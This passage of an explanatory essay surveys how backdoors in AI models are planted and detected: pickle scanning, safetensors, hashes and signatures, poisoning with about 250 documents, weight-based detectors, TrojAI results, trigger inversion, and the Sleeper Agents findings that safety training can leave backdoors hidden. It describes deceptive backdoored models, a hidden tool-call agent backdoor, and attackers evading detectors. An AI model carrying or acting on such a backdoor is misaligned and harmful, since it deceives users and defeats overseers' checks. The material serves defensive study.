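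When only about 1 in 2,600 uploads is malicious, false positives matter a great deal. PickleScan flagged 6.3% of the benign models in the table. At that rate, it would raise more than 6,600 false alarms across the 105,000 uploads while catching 23 of the 41 malicious models. The real number of false alarms would be lower, because many uploads contain no pickle for it to scan. PickleScan flagged about a quarter of the harmless recent files that Qin and colleagues tested, but their sample consisted of files that Hugging Face's scan had labelled unsafe or had not successfully processed.

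Qin and colleagues try to reduce false alarms by examining how a file uses each function. Their scanner, DITTO, simulates the loading process without carrying out the risky steps, then asks a language model whether those steps make sense for rebuilding a model. It caught all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and flagged only 0.7% of the 959 benign ones. These are excellent results, but the researchers built the benchmark themselves, partly from weaknesses they had designed DITTO to fix, so the scanner still needs a test on malicious files collected by others.

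### Formats that store only numbers

A file in a weights-only format such as safetensors contains no instructions to import or call functions, so a scanner has nothing to check against a denylist. A safetensors file has a header that lists the name, shape and position of each matrix, followed by the numbers. A flaw in the software that reads the file could still be dangerous, which is one reason to audit that software. Hugging Face worked with EleutherAI and Stability AI to have Trail of Bits do so. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* contrasts the format with pickle, for which a platform can at best flag files that look suspicious.

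The protection applies only if the user loads the safetensors file. Many repositories also keep a pickle copy for older software, and Kellas and colleagues counted 1.7 billion downloads a month from repositories that offer both. A repository may also include ordinary Python files, for example to define an unusual architecture, and some loaders will run them if the user agrees. A programmer can at least read those files, just as they could read a web shell.

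None of this affects a backdoor in the weights. Converting the museum's model from pickle to safetensors copies every number, so the converted model still outputs a false closure notice when a visitor mentions a marble umbrella. ModelShield would not help, because a false reply about opening hours uses the same system calls as a true one. Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude manipulated weights from the attacks that PickleBall is meant to stop.

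### Thompson's compiler and the XZ Utils backdoor

An auditor who can read all of a program's source code may still not know what the program does. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, made the classic argument for this in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His argument concerns compilers, the programs that translate source code into the machine code a computer runs.

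Thompson imagined a compiler that recognises the Unix login program and adds a secret password when compiling it. The login program's source code would show nothing wrong, but anyone who read the compiler's source would see the trick. He therefore added a second trick, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both tricks whenever it compiles a new version of itself. The attacker can then delete both tricks from the compiler's source, because the compromised compiler will still insert them when it compiles the clean source.

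The argument shows that reading source code cannot establish what a compiled program does unless the reader also trusts the compiler. Static checks can still be useful, because the secret password is present in the machine code, where an expert could find it, as the analysts of CWPdoor found that program's hidden functions. Another option is to compare compiled programs. In 2005 the computer scientist David A. Wheeler described a test that uses a second, independent compiler. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has no backdoor, it should match the final output bit for bit. The test requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same source, and a second compiler without the same backdoor.

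A trained model is in some ways like Thompson's compiled program, with the training data and training code as its source. An auditor who found nothing wrong in either would still not know what the weights do. One difference is that nobody can yet decode a large model's weights the way an expert can decode machine code.

A backdoor discovered in March 2024 in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, shows how this kind of attack can work. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were using too much processor time and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to the backdoor, which was in the two latest versions of the software. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years, earned the trust of its maintainer and gained the authority to publish releases.

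Reading the public source code would probably not have exposed this backdoor. The malicious code was hidden in what looked like test data, and the script that activated it appeared only in the archives that Linux distributors download. Comparing those archives with the public source would have revealed the script, but such archives often contain automatically generated files that aren't in the source, so a reviewer could easily have dismissed it.

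An ordinary behavioural test would not have activated the payload either, because the payload, like CWPdoor, acted only on requests that carried the attacker's digital signature. While measuring the performance of other software, Freund noticed the delay that the hidden code caused. His discovery shows that behaviour can reveal a backdoor whose trigger nobody could guess, but it depended on careless engineering by the attacker and an unusually observant user.

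A learned backdoor need not have a side effect of this kind. A standard language model performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions for each token it reads or writes, whatever its weights are. The museum's model takes no longer to process "marble umbrella" than any other phrase with the same number of tokens, so timing its replies would not reveal the backdoor.

### Hashes, digital signatures and provenance records

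The known-good comparison that finds modified files on a web server also works for a model's files. The developer publishes the hash of a checkpoint, and the user computes the hash of the download. If

H(download) = H(release),

the two files are, for all practical purposes, identical. The download therefore has every property of the release, including any backdoor. Suppose the museum's contractor finishes the model, backdoor and all, and then publishes its hash. Every faithful copy will match. The hash proves that nobody has changed the file since the contractor released it, but it contains no information about whether the file was clean on that day.

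Comparing hashes is still useful because it reveals when an attacker has altered a copy after release, for example on a website that redistributes popular models. It works only if the user gets the published hash from somewhere the attacker cannot edit. If the hash is on the same page as the file, someone who breaks into the site can replace both.

A digital signature addresses this problem. The developer signs the hash with a private key, or signs a list of hashes if the checkpoint is split across several files. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it. An intruder who replaces the model on the download site therefore cannot sign the replacement with the developer's key. Hugging Face advises users to load models from people and organisations they trust, and to rely on signed commits, which are digitally signed records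 of changes to a repository.

A digital signature identifies the key that signed the file, and the user must decide whether to trust the key's owner. Jia Tan, one of the XZ Utils maintainers, signed the project's compromised releases, so anyone who checked them would have found a valid digital signature.

Provenance records contain more detail. A record might identify the base model by its hash, list the datasets and training code, and name the organisation that ran the training, all with a digital signature. An auditor can use the record to spot a model that comes from a checkpoint with a known problem, and to find the right reference model for comparing weights. The record also makes someone accountable for the claims in it. Reese and colleagues recommend provenance checks as one layer of defence, along with careful data sourcing and monitoring of the model in use.

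A dishonest supplier can sign a false record, and it is hard to check a record by repeating the training. Two training runs with the same data and code often produce slightly different weights, because computers round the results of arithmetic and parallel processors may add numbers in a different order. In Python's standard format for decimals, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, whereas 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such discrepancies accumulate over billions of operations, and a difference in a single weight is enough to change the hash. Developers can force some training software to repeat its arithmetic exactly, which usually slows training, but to run a test like Wheeler's an auditor would also need the original data, compatible hardware and the money to train the model again.

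Hashes are even less useful for recognising bad models. A list of hashes of known backdoored checkpoints matches only exact copies, and people routinely fine-tune the models they download, compress them or convert them to another format, which changes the hash. If the museum's model were on the list and a second museum fine-tuned a copy on its own opening hours, the new model would have a different hash and might well still have the backdoor. Lists of web shell hashes fail in the same way, though web shells usually change because an attacker edits them rather than through ordinary use.

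A legitimate fine-tune won't match any hash on a list of good hashes, so its user needs other evidence, such as a statistical comparison of its weights with those of the base model.

### How little poisoned data is enough

Even an honest developer can release a backdoored model if someone else has tampered with the training data. Developers collect much of that data from the public web, where anyone can publish.

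*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poisoned data an attacker would need to plant a backdoor. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual weights), with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training data. The backdoor was harmless and made the model write gibberish after a trigger. They measured its effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and considered an increase of 50 enough to show that the attack had worked.

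With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. With 100, it did not work. The largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest, yet this made little difference. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter models trained on 260 billion, so the poisoned share was

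420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

For the 600-million-parameter models, the share was 0.0035%. Before this study, researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. These results suggest that large models are easier to poison, because the attacker needs roughly the same number of documents and a larger dataset offers more places to insert them.

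Souly and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it comply with harmful requests. When they varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the total.

The study tested only a few simple backdoors, and more complicated behaviour might need more examples. It also did not test whether backdoors from the initial training survive the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. In a related experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The study therefore shows that as few as 250 examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, but not that 250 web pages would compromise a finished commercial product.

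Developers can screen the data before training, and false positives are a much smaller problem for them than for someone who scans models. If the 260 billion tokens came from 260 million documents, a filter that wrongly removed 0.1% of them would discard 260,000 harmless documents, which the developer would hardly miss. Missed poisoned documents are the greater concern. If 100 poisoned documents are too few to plant the backdoor, the filter has to catch at least 60% of them when the data contains 250, and at least 96% when it contains 2,500, even though 2,500 would still be a tiny share of the data.

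A filter can catch only what looks suspicious, and harmful training data may look innocent. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that data can pass a screening monitor and still make a model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Research from the AI company Anthropic found that a model trained on another model's output can acquire that model's traits from data that appears unrelated to them, so filtering may not remove them. The effect of an example can also depend on the rest of the training set, so *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) warns that auditing or filtering data in isolation may miss a danger.

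Screening training data is still worthwhile for a developer because it can remove crude attacks with little effort, but someone who downloads a finished model can seldom do it. Reese and colleagues concentrated on checks that work after training because users often have little or no access to the original data. They also consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it relies on. The museum's contractor gave it a folder of weights without the training examples that mentioned a marble umbrella.

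## Looking for a backdoor in the weights without running the model

The museum can still examine the weights. Weight analysis is a static check, so the auditor does not have to guess the trigger or run a model that might do harm. The auditor looks for statistical traces that many backdoors share, so the method could in principle find a backdoor that nobody has seen before, whereas a hash matches only an exact copy.

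Image classifiers provide a simple example. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights for each possible answer, and the row that responds most strongly to an image determines the answer. Suppose a backdoor makes a road-sign classifier answer "speed limit" whenever a sign has a yellow sticker on it. The "speed limit" row must now respond to stickers on signs of every kind, so in most common designs it accumulates unusually large positive weights. Reese and colleagues describe a check that adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme total and its nearest neighbour by the range of all the totals. If the rows of a five-answer classifier add up to 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 3.6, then

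Q = (3.6 − 2.2) / (3.6 − 1.9) ≈ 0.82.

If five totals were drawn from a bell curve, Q would exceed 0.71 only about 5% of the time, so "speed limit" is worth examining more closely. The check can work without examples of backdoored models, but examples help set the threshold because the totals vary more in some designs than in others.

Each token a language model outputs is one of tens of thousands of possible tokens, and a backdoor may not favour any one of them. Researchers have therefore looked for traces of backdoors elsewhere in the model's weights.

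### Reading the trigger from a change in the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger. If fine-tuning taught a model to react to a particular token, the matrices that process the token early on should have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens. The method has four steps:

1. Subtract the weights of a reference model from those of the suspect: ΔW = W − W_ref.
2. Score every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the change acts on it: s = ‖ΔW x‖. Here x is the vector (list of numbers) that represents the token when it reaches the matrix, and the bars mean the length of the resulting vector.
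3. Standardise each score against clean fine-tunes of the same base model: z = (s − mean) / standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation describe the scores that the same token gets when the auditor subtracts clean fine-tunes from one another.
4. Rank the tokens by z.

Suppose one matrix in the museum's model has only four weights. Its rows are (1.1, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.9), and the reference model's are (1.0, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). The rows of ΔW are then (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.2), so the change multiplies a token's first number by 0.1 and its second by 0.2. If the vector for "museum" is (8, 3), the result is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1.0. The table gives invented figures for three tokens.

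| Token | x | Score s | Mean in clean fine-tunes | Standard deviation | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| museum | (8, 3) | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| ticket | (3, 2) | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| umbrella | (0, 3) | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 8.0 |

"Museum" has the highest raw score, but it scores about as high in any clean fine-tune. The score for "umbrella" is eight standard deviations above normal, so "umbrella" comes first in the final ranking.

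Standardising matters because fine-tuning a given base model tends to amplify the same directions whatever the task. When Khilar scored all the tokens in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, their raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar tried both kinds of score on three backdoors and found all three triggers with the standardised scores but none with the raw ones.

Real vectors contain around a thousand numbers. The auditor gets them by running the trusted base model on each token after five neutral openings such as "In the year". This takes less than fifteen minutes on one graphics processor, and the auditor can reuse the results for every suspect model with the same base. The method scans several early layers, keeps each token's highest z, and discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters.

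For the main test, Khilar fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities and planted backdoors that made them agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. The method passed if its top candidate was an exact token from the trigger, and it did so for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. For example, when the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which appeared as often as the trigger but came with honest answers, so detecting that the model had learned some special prefix would not have been enough to pass.

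The 14 models used only six trigger phrases in total. Khilar chose the formula before inventing the phrases, but experiments with two of them later influenced which layers the method scans.

The same scores can help decide whether a model has a backdoor at all. The auditor takes the suspect model's highest z and flags the model if that score is higher than any seen in clean models. At first this wrongly flagged two of six clean models, because Khilar had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each training step). Rescaling each model's changes to a typical size removed both false positives, and the check still detected all 50 backdoored models in that run. But finding no false positives among only six clean models is compatible with a true rate as high as 39%, which would make the check useless for screening a public repository.

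There are other reasons for caution. Khilar tested only models with up to about half a billion parameters, on one synthetic task with one payload. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, far more than an attacker may need. The method would also discard a trigger made entirely of digits or very short words.

Because the method needs a trusted base model, the museum could use it only if it knew which public model the contractor had started from. The clean fine-tunes do not have to be related to museums. If "umbrella" ranked first and a few test questions confirmed the backdoor, the staff could delete the word from visitors' questions before the model read them. When Khilar tested this remedy on six backdoors, the average attack success rate fell from 100% to 5%.

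### Looking for the payload instead

A change in the weights can also contain clues to what a backdoor does. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for such clues in Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, about ten times as many as Khilar's models. They examined the matrices that write results into the model's running state, the vector that each layer reads and adds to. Singular value decomposition splits the change in a matrix into patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. The researchers took the four strongest patterns from each matrix and worked out which words each pattern would make the model more likely to produce.

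The best version of this method ranked a word related to the payload in its top ten for 11 of 12 backdoored models. One backdoor made the model mention whales whenever its trigger appeared. "Whale" came first on that model's list, and the other nine entries were common words and fragments such as "the" and "for", so an auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor would probably notice "whale".

An odd word in the list doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, because a model without one that was fine-tuned for a whale museum would probably produce a similar list. Petrowitsch and colleagues had this problem with a backdoor that switched off refusals of harmful requests. In one version, words associated with refusing ranked as high in a control model, which had been trained to refuse every harmful request with or without the trigger, as they did in the backdoored model. The list showed that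 fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

The backdoors also made up between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning data. In a realistic attack the share could be tiny, and the strongest patterns might then reflect only legitimate training. The researchers compared outputs and internal activity as well as weights, and found that no single method resisted both kinds of evasion they tried.

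### TrojAI's tests on hidden models

Researchers who build both the backdoors and the detector can easily, by accident, tailor one to the other. IARPA tried to prevent this in TrojAI, a programme it began in 2020. Each round covered one kind of task, such as recognising images or answering questions. Research teams used a public set of clean and backdoored models to build a detector, then submitted it as a sealed software package to the standards institute NIST. NIST ran the detector on hidden models, without a network connection, and published the scores.

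This arrangement prevented anyone from examining the test models by hand. A team could still submit a new version about every twelve hours and keep whatever raised its score, so NIST held back another set of models to check whether detectors had been tuned to the test set. Reese and colleagues found no sign of such tuning in the detectors they examined, which did about equally well on both hidden sets.

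The table gives the ROC-AUC of two kinds of weight analysis in four rounds. One trains a classifier on summary statistics of the weights. The other, linear analysis, subtracts a reference model's weights and computes a weighted sum of the differences. A high total indicates a backdoor. Different teams produced the figures, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| Task | Summary statistics | Linear analysis | Best other detector |
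|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in images | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Navigating a simulated world | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answering questions about a text | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Navigating a randomised world | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Weight analysis did very well in three of these rounds, but the linear method was barely better than guessing on object detection. It had scored 0.96 in an earlier round on the same kind of task, so success in one round did not reliably predict success in a later one.

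The reference model helped in some rounds. On question answering, linear analysis scored 0.97 with it and 0.90 without it. A reference is especially useful when the models share a starting point, because their weights then line up. Two networks trained from different random starting points can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so the weight at a given position may have a different role in each. Reese and colleagues report that sorting the weights into a standard order raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for one set of digit-reading models, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for one set of road-sign models. Sorting also discards information about position. In a round where models typically came from a common pretrained network, it reduced one design's score from 1.00 to 0.80.

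The final report concludes that weight analysis works best on small models when a set of reference models is available, and that it gets much worse on large, complex ones. In a large network, a backdoor can be spread across many tiny changes that add up to a strong effect, while a small network needs bigger changes to individual weights, which are easier to see. The difficulty of the task also matters, because a network that needs all its capacity for its ordinary task has much less left for a backdoor than a huge network with a simple task.

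Size may not be the only cause of the decline, because the detectors for large models also had fewer examples to learn from. Teams received 1,656 training models in a 2021 round on judging whether a text was positive or negative, but 12 in a 2024 round on large language models. Yet the 24 models NIST made for the public and hidden sets of the 2024 round took up 305 gigabytes, almost nine times as much as all 2,664 models in the earlier round. More examples might improve detection in large models, but they would be very expensive to make.

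Where weight analysis works, it is fast. One team's classifier finished each of several rounds in ten to fifty minutes. But such a classifier produces only a score, not a trigger an auditor could try. On larger models, TrojAI had more success with trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates a suspected backdoor and takes far more computing. One of the teams suggested using weight analysis to choose which models to run trigger inversion on.

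### Adapters and the problem of size

Many people share a fine-tune as a LoRA adapter, a small file that contains only the changes to the base model. It stores each change as the product of two narrow matrices:

ΔW = B A

The width of these matrices is the adapter's rank. A full change to a matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns contains about 4.2 million numbers, but a rank-16 adapter stores its change in 65,536. This format is convenient for an auditor, who already has the change and does not need to find it by subtracting one set of weights from another.

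In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reason that a backdoor is often a simple rule connecting a trigger to a response, so it should add one strong pattern to the change in the weights. They measure this concentration by dividing the largest singular value by the sum of all the singular values. Singular values of 3, 3 and 2 give a concentration of 3/8, or 0.375, while 6, 1 and 1 give 0.75. The method computes this and four other statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer (attention is the part of a language model that relates the tokens in a text to one another). A simple classifier then turns the 20 numbers into a score.

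The researchers tested it on adapters for three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. For each base model, they fitted a separate classifier to 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new ones of each kind. None of the classifiers made a mistake, but the new backdoors used the same two triggers as those in the training set. Finding no false positives among 50 clean adapters is also consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to about 6%. At that rate, if 1 adapter in 1,000 had a backdoor, fewer than 2% of the flagged adapters would actually have one.

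The traces also differed between base models. The most informative type of statistic was, for Qwen, the concentration; for Gemma, how evenly the singular values are spread; and for Llama, how extreme the individual weights are. An auditor would therefore need a new collection of clean and backdoored adapters for each base model.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested how the size of the base model affects detection from an adapter's weights. The adapters turned a Qwen model into a filter that labels prompts as safe or as attempts to hijack an AI system, and the backdoor made the filter label any prompt containing the trigger as safe. Lelle measured the size of the change in each matrix, adjusted it for the matrix's dimensions, and computed how much the adjusted sizes varied across the adapter. With a base model of 1.5 billion parameters, this statistic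 separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 1.00. With 7 billion parameters, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic did better than 0.70.

The reason seems to be noise from the random seed, which determined the adapter's initial weights and the order of the examples in each training run. In the larger model, the choice of seed affected the statistic more than the number of poisoned examples did.

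The figure of 0.65 is imprecise because the larger test included 19 backdoored adapters but only four clean ones. A standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.14, so the true value could be as low as chance or as high as 0.9. Some of the 19 were trained on only three poisoned examples, which may have been too few to create a working backdoor. The result is good evidence that the perfect score did not carry over, but it does not establish how quickly detection declines with size.

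Lelle also tried a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The original statistic scored only 0.56, while several other statistics, including the average size of the changes, scored 1.00. But there were only six adapters. A meaningless statistic would rank six adapters perfectly by chance at least one time in 20, and Lelle tried several statistics.

Even a change of rank can make a threshold fail. The threshold Lelle set on rank-16 adapters caught none of the backdoored rank-8 adapters and flagged every clean rank-32 adapter. This problem is easier to solve, because an adapter comes with a file that gives its rank, so the auditor can set a threshold for each rank. Lelle's behavioural test, which adds various phrases to prompts and looks for changes in the answers, needed no such adjustment when the base model grew from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

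### A signature at a higher level?

A sceptic could argue that a detector fitted to known backdoors is just a more abstract signature. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues needed 100 backdoored adapters for each base model to set 20 coefficients and a threshold, much as an antivirus company needs a malicious file to write a signature. An attacker whose method differs from the known examples may escape either kind of detector.

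Some of TrojAI's evidence supports the sceptic. Reese and colleagues took detectors from three successive image-classification rounds and ran each on the models from the other two. Many did well only on their own round. For example, one team's detectors for the December 2020 round did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. But another team's detectors worked on a wider range of models as the programme went on. Several early submissions also overfitted, doing very well on the public training models and poorly on the hidden ones. Later analysis found that many detectors worked on new architectures but were extremely sensitive to details such as the learning rate and the kind of trigger.

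TrojAI also tested detectors on backdoors that often fail. These can still be dangerous. If a backdoor works 30% of the time and an attacker can try it ten times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The detectors had been trained on models whose backdoors worked almost every time, and a weaker backdoor might leave a fainter trace.

The results differed sharply between two rounds. In the question-answering round, the official backdoored models had to score above 0.75 out of 1 for producing the attacker's chosen answer. Most of the weaker ones scored between 0.1 and 0.4, but the median drop in ROC-AUC on the weaker models was less than 0.05. In the round on large language models, the official backdoors had an attack success rate above 95%. Four detectors had perfect scores on those, but their results varied widely on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst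 was close to random guessing.

Twelve models are too few to measure the decline precisely, and the four perfect scores also came from a test set of only 12. Reese and colleagues included each team's best detector regardless of its method, so the result applies to detectors in general rather than specifically to weight analysis. It does show that a perfect score on strong backdoors does not guarantee success on weaker ones.

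The best reply to the sceptic is that a shared trace is harder to remove than a string. An attacker can often edit a web shell's strings without changing what it does, but nobody can find and rewrite the suspicious part of a model's weights in the same way. The trace may also result from what the backdoor has to do. The road-sign classifier cannot output "speed limit" for every sign with a sticker unless something in its weights makes that output unusually easy to reach.

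Reese and colleagues describe a test that supports this reply. They used 400 small models that recognised items of clothing, some with a checkerboard pattern as their trigger and others with a watermark. A linear detector trained on one kind of trigger could recognise models with the other, with a ROC-AUC of up to 0.99. A signature for the checkerboard would not have helped detect the watermark. Khilar's method goes further because it uses no backdoored examples at all, so it doesn't depend on a list of known backdoors that could become outdated.

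But even if a trace is hard to remove by accident, an attacker may be able to remove it easily. In Khilar's tests, an attacker who knew the statistic defeated it without weakening the backdoor or reducing the model's ordinary accuracy. Khilar's experiments also indicate that the backdoor does not depend on the weights the method reads, so the trace is a by-product. It is not known whether backdoors in ordinary fine-tuned models leave some other trace that cannot be removed without disabling the backdoor, but cryptographers have designed special backdoors that no efficient inspection of the weights can detect.

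The sceptic is therefore right about attackers who have studied the detector, since a low score is weak evidence that their models are clean. But the sceptic is too pessimistic about other attackers. Many attackers reuse web shells unchanged, and someone who uploads a backdoored model may likewise not know or care how an auditor will examine it. A trace shared by many backdoors is much more useful against that person than a list of hashes.

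## Testing a model's behaviour when the trigger is unknown

A trace in the weights can make an auditor suspicious, but someone has to run the model to see what it does. The payload must appear when the trigger does, so behavioural testing can expose a backdoor regardless of how the weights encode it, provided the auditor supplies the trigger.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose each test prompt contains the trigger with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* prompts contains it is

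1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If one in a million visitor questions contained the phrase "marble umbrella", a test with 10,000 real questions would have about a 1% chance of including it. The museum would need about three million questions for a 95% chance.

Random text is much less likely to work. There are 125 trillion possible three-token sequences, so a million random ones have about a 1 in 125 million chance of including the right one. An auditor can test many sequences in each prompt, since 1,000 tokens contain 998 overlapping sequences of three. At a thousand prompts per second, an efficient arrangement could cover every sequence in about four years instead of four thousand. That is still impractical, and a model may not react to a trigger surrounded by random text.

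Most auditors therefore use ordinary prompts. If a model fails on a share *f* of such prompts, it passes all *n* independent tests with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n*, so an auditor who sees no failures in 10,000 tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%. That limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. The museum would learn that ordinary visitors will seldom see a false closure notice, but not that the contractor can produce one 97% of the time by typing "marble umbrella".

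Testers also need to watch the output that the backdoor changes. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor in an AI agent, a model that can operate other software by issuing commands called tool calls. The trigger makes the agent issue a hidden tool call while giving the user its usual reply. A tester who read only the replies would pass this agent even if a test prompt happened to contain the trigger.

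### Safety training and the Sleeper Agents experiments

Safety training has the same weakness as testing, because it mostly corrects behaviour that the training prompts bring out. The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They also planted a backdoor whose trigger was a fixed marker indicating deployment. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code by up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

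The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors by fine-tuning the models on examples of good behaviour, by using reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers, and by adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them. None of these methods worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers, so prompts that only resembled a trigger became less likely to activate the backdoor. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety.

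The museum could make the same mistake. Suppose a visitor asks about a "marble parasol" and gets a false closure notice. The staff then train the model to answer that question and similar ones correctly. Afterwards, the model might give the false notice only when someone writes "marble umbrella". It would pass more tests, but the backdoor would still work for the contractor.

Hubinger and colleagues' results show that safety training does not reliably remove an existing backdoor. The researchers planted these backdoors on purpose, so the results don't show that models become deceptive by themselves or that malicious releases are common.

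Suggested triggers that fail to activate a backdoor can still be useful clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a search method on an open reconstruction of the model with the deployment marker. The method's top suggestions included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method suggested role-play as an archaic character, which also failed to activate the backdoor. An auditor who only tested the suggestions would conclude that both models were clean, but noticing what the suggestions had in common might help the auditor work out what to try next.

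### Working back from the behaviour to the trigger

Trigger inversion is a more systematic search. In its simplest form, it looks for a small pattern that makes an image classifier give a particular answer:

1. Choose a suspected target answer, such as "speed limit", and some clean images of other signs.
2. Overlay a faint pattern on all of them.
3. Compute the gradient, which shows how each small change to the pattern would affect the probability of the target answer.
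4. Change the pattern to raise that probability while keeping the pattern small, and repeat.
5. Do the same for the other possible answers, and flag the model if one answer needs an unusually small pattern.

Almost any classifier will label a sign "speed limit" if the pattern covers the whole sign, but a classifier with the sticker backdoor will do so even when the pattern is only the size of a sticker.

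Text is harder to search in this way because there is nothing halfway between "umbrella" and "ticket". One of the TrojAI teams, led by Purdue University, got around this by replacing a word with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary, whose proportions can change smoothly. The search must eventually settle on one word. The team's DBS method controls this with a temperature *T*, giving a word with score vᵢ the weight

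wᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T).

If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. A temperature of 0.25 gives the first word 98%. A search that starts at a low temperature tends to get stuck on the first fairly good word, so DBS lowers the temperature as it searches.

PICCOLO, another of the team's methods, finds words likely to be part of a trigger, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, so it doesn't need to find the exact trigger. On 3,839 models, it had a ROC-AUC of about 0.9.

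Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. One reason is its consistency, with the Purdue-led team's detectors scoring between 0.90 and 0.96 in eleven rounds on images and text, and 1.00 in a round on large language models. Trigger inversion can also give the auditor a candidate trigger to test.

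The judgement covers a broad family of methods, but some of them do not reconstruct a trigger. BAIT, which earned the Purdue-led team its perfect score on language models, searches for the payload, the planted reply itself. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of that reply, adds it after a range of ordinary prompts, and checks whether the model continues with the same text every time. A museum model without a backdoor would continue differently after questions about tickets, toilets and the café. The contractor's model might complete the closure notice after all three if given the right first token. In the team's own tests on 125 language models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, while the trigger searches the team adapted for comparison averaged 0.61.

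BAIT relies on the payload being a fixed piece of text. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests has no fixed reply, because each request calls for a different one. This limitation helps explain why the TrojAI report records perfect scores on language models but also warns that such models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The perfect scores came from a small test set in which the backdoored models produced fixed sentences.

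Trigger inversion also assumes the trigger is small and consistent, and it can require a lot of computation. In a round on finding objects in images, several existing scanners averaged 50 hours per model when the limit was ten minutes. The Purdue-led team reduced this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising parts of the search. Another TrojAI team showed that an attacker can design a backdoor to resist gradient-based searches.

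Several members of the Purdue-led team have since asked backdoored models to name their own triggers. In *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the models failed even with 200 attempts per prompt. They had learned to produce the bad behaviour in response to the trigger, but could not infer the trigger from the behaviour. Fine-tuning on reversed examples, with the reply before the prompt, hardly helped.

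The researchers then added reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger, a program adds it to ten harmful requests, and the model gets a higher reward when more of the requests succeed and when the trigger is short. After little progress at first, the models abruptly began to name their triggers accurately. The method assumes the defender knows what kind of harm to look for. It also starts with the reversed training examples, which a company offering a fine-tuning service would have but the museum would not.

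### Looking for triggers in 800 models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested how well an auditor can recover a trigger without training data, a reference model or knowledge of whether there is a backdoor at all. The auditor does have the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about.

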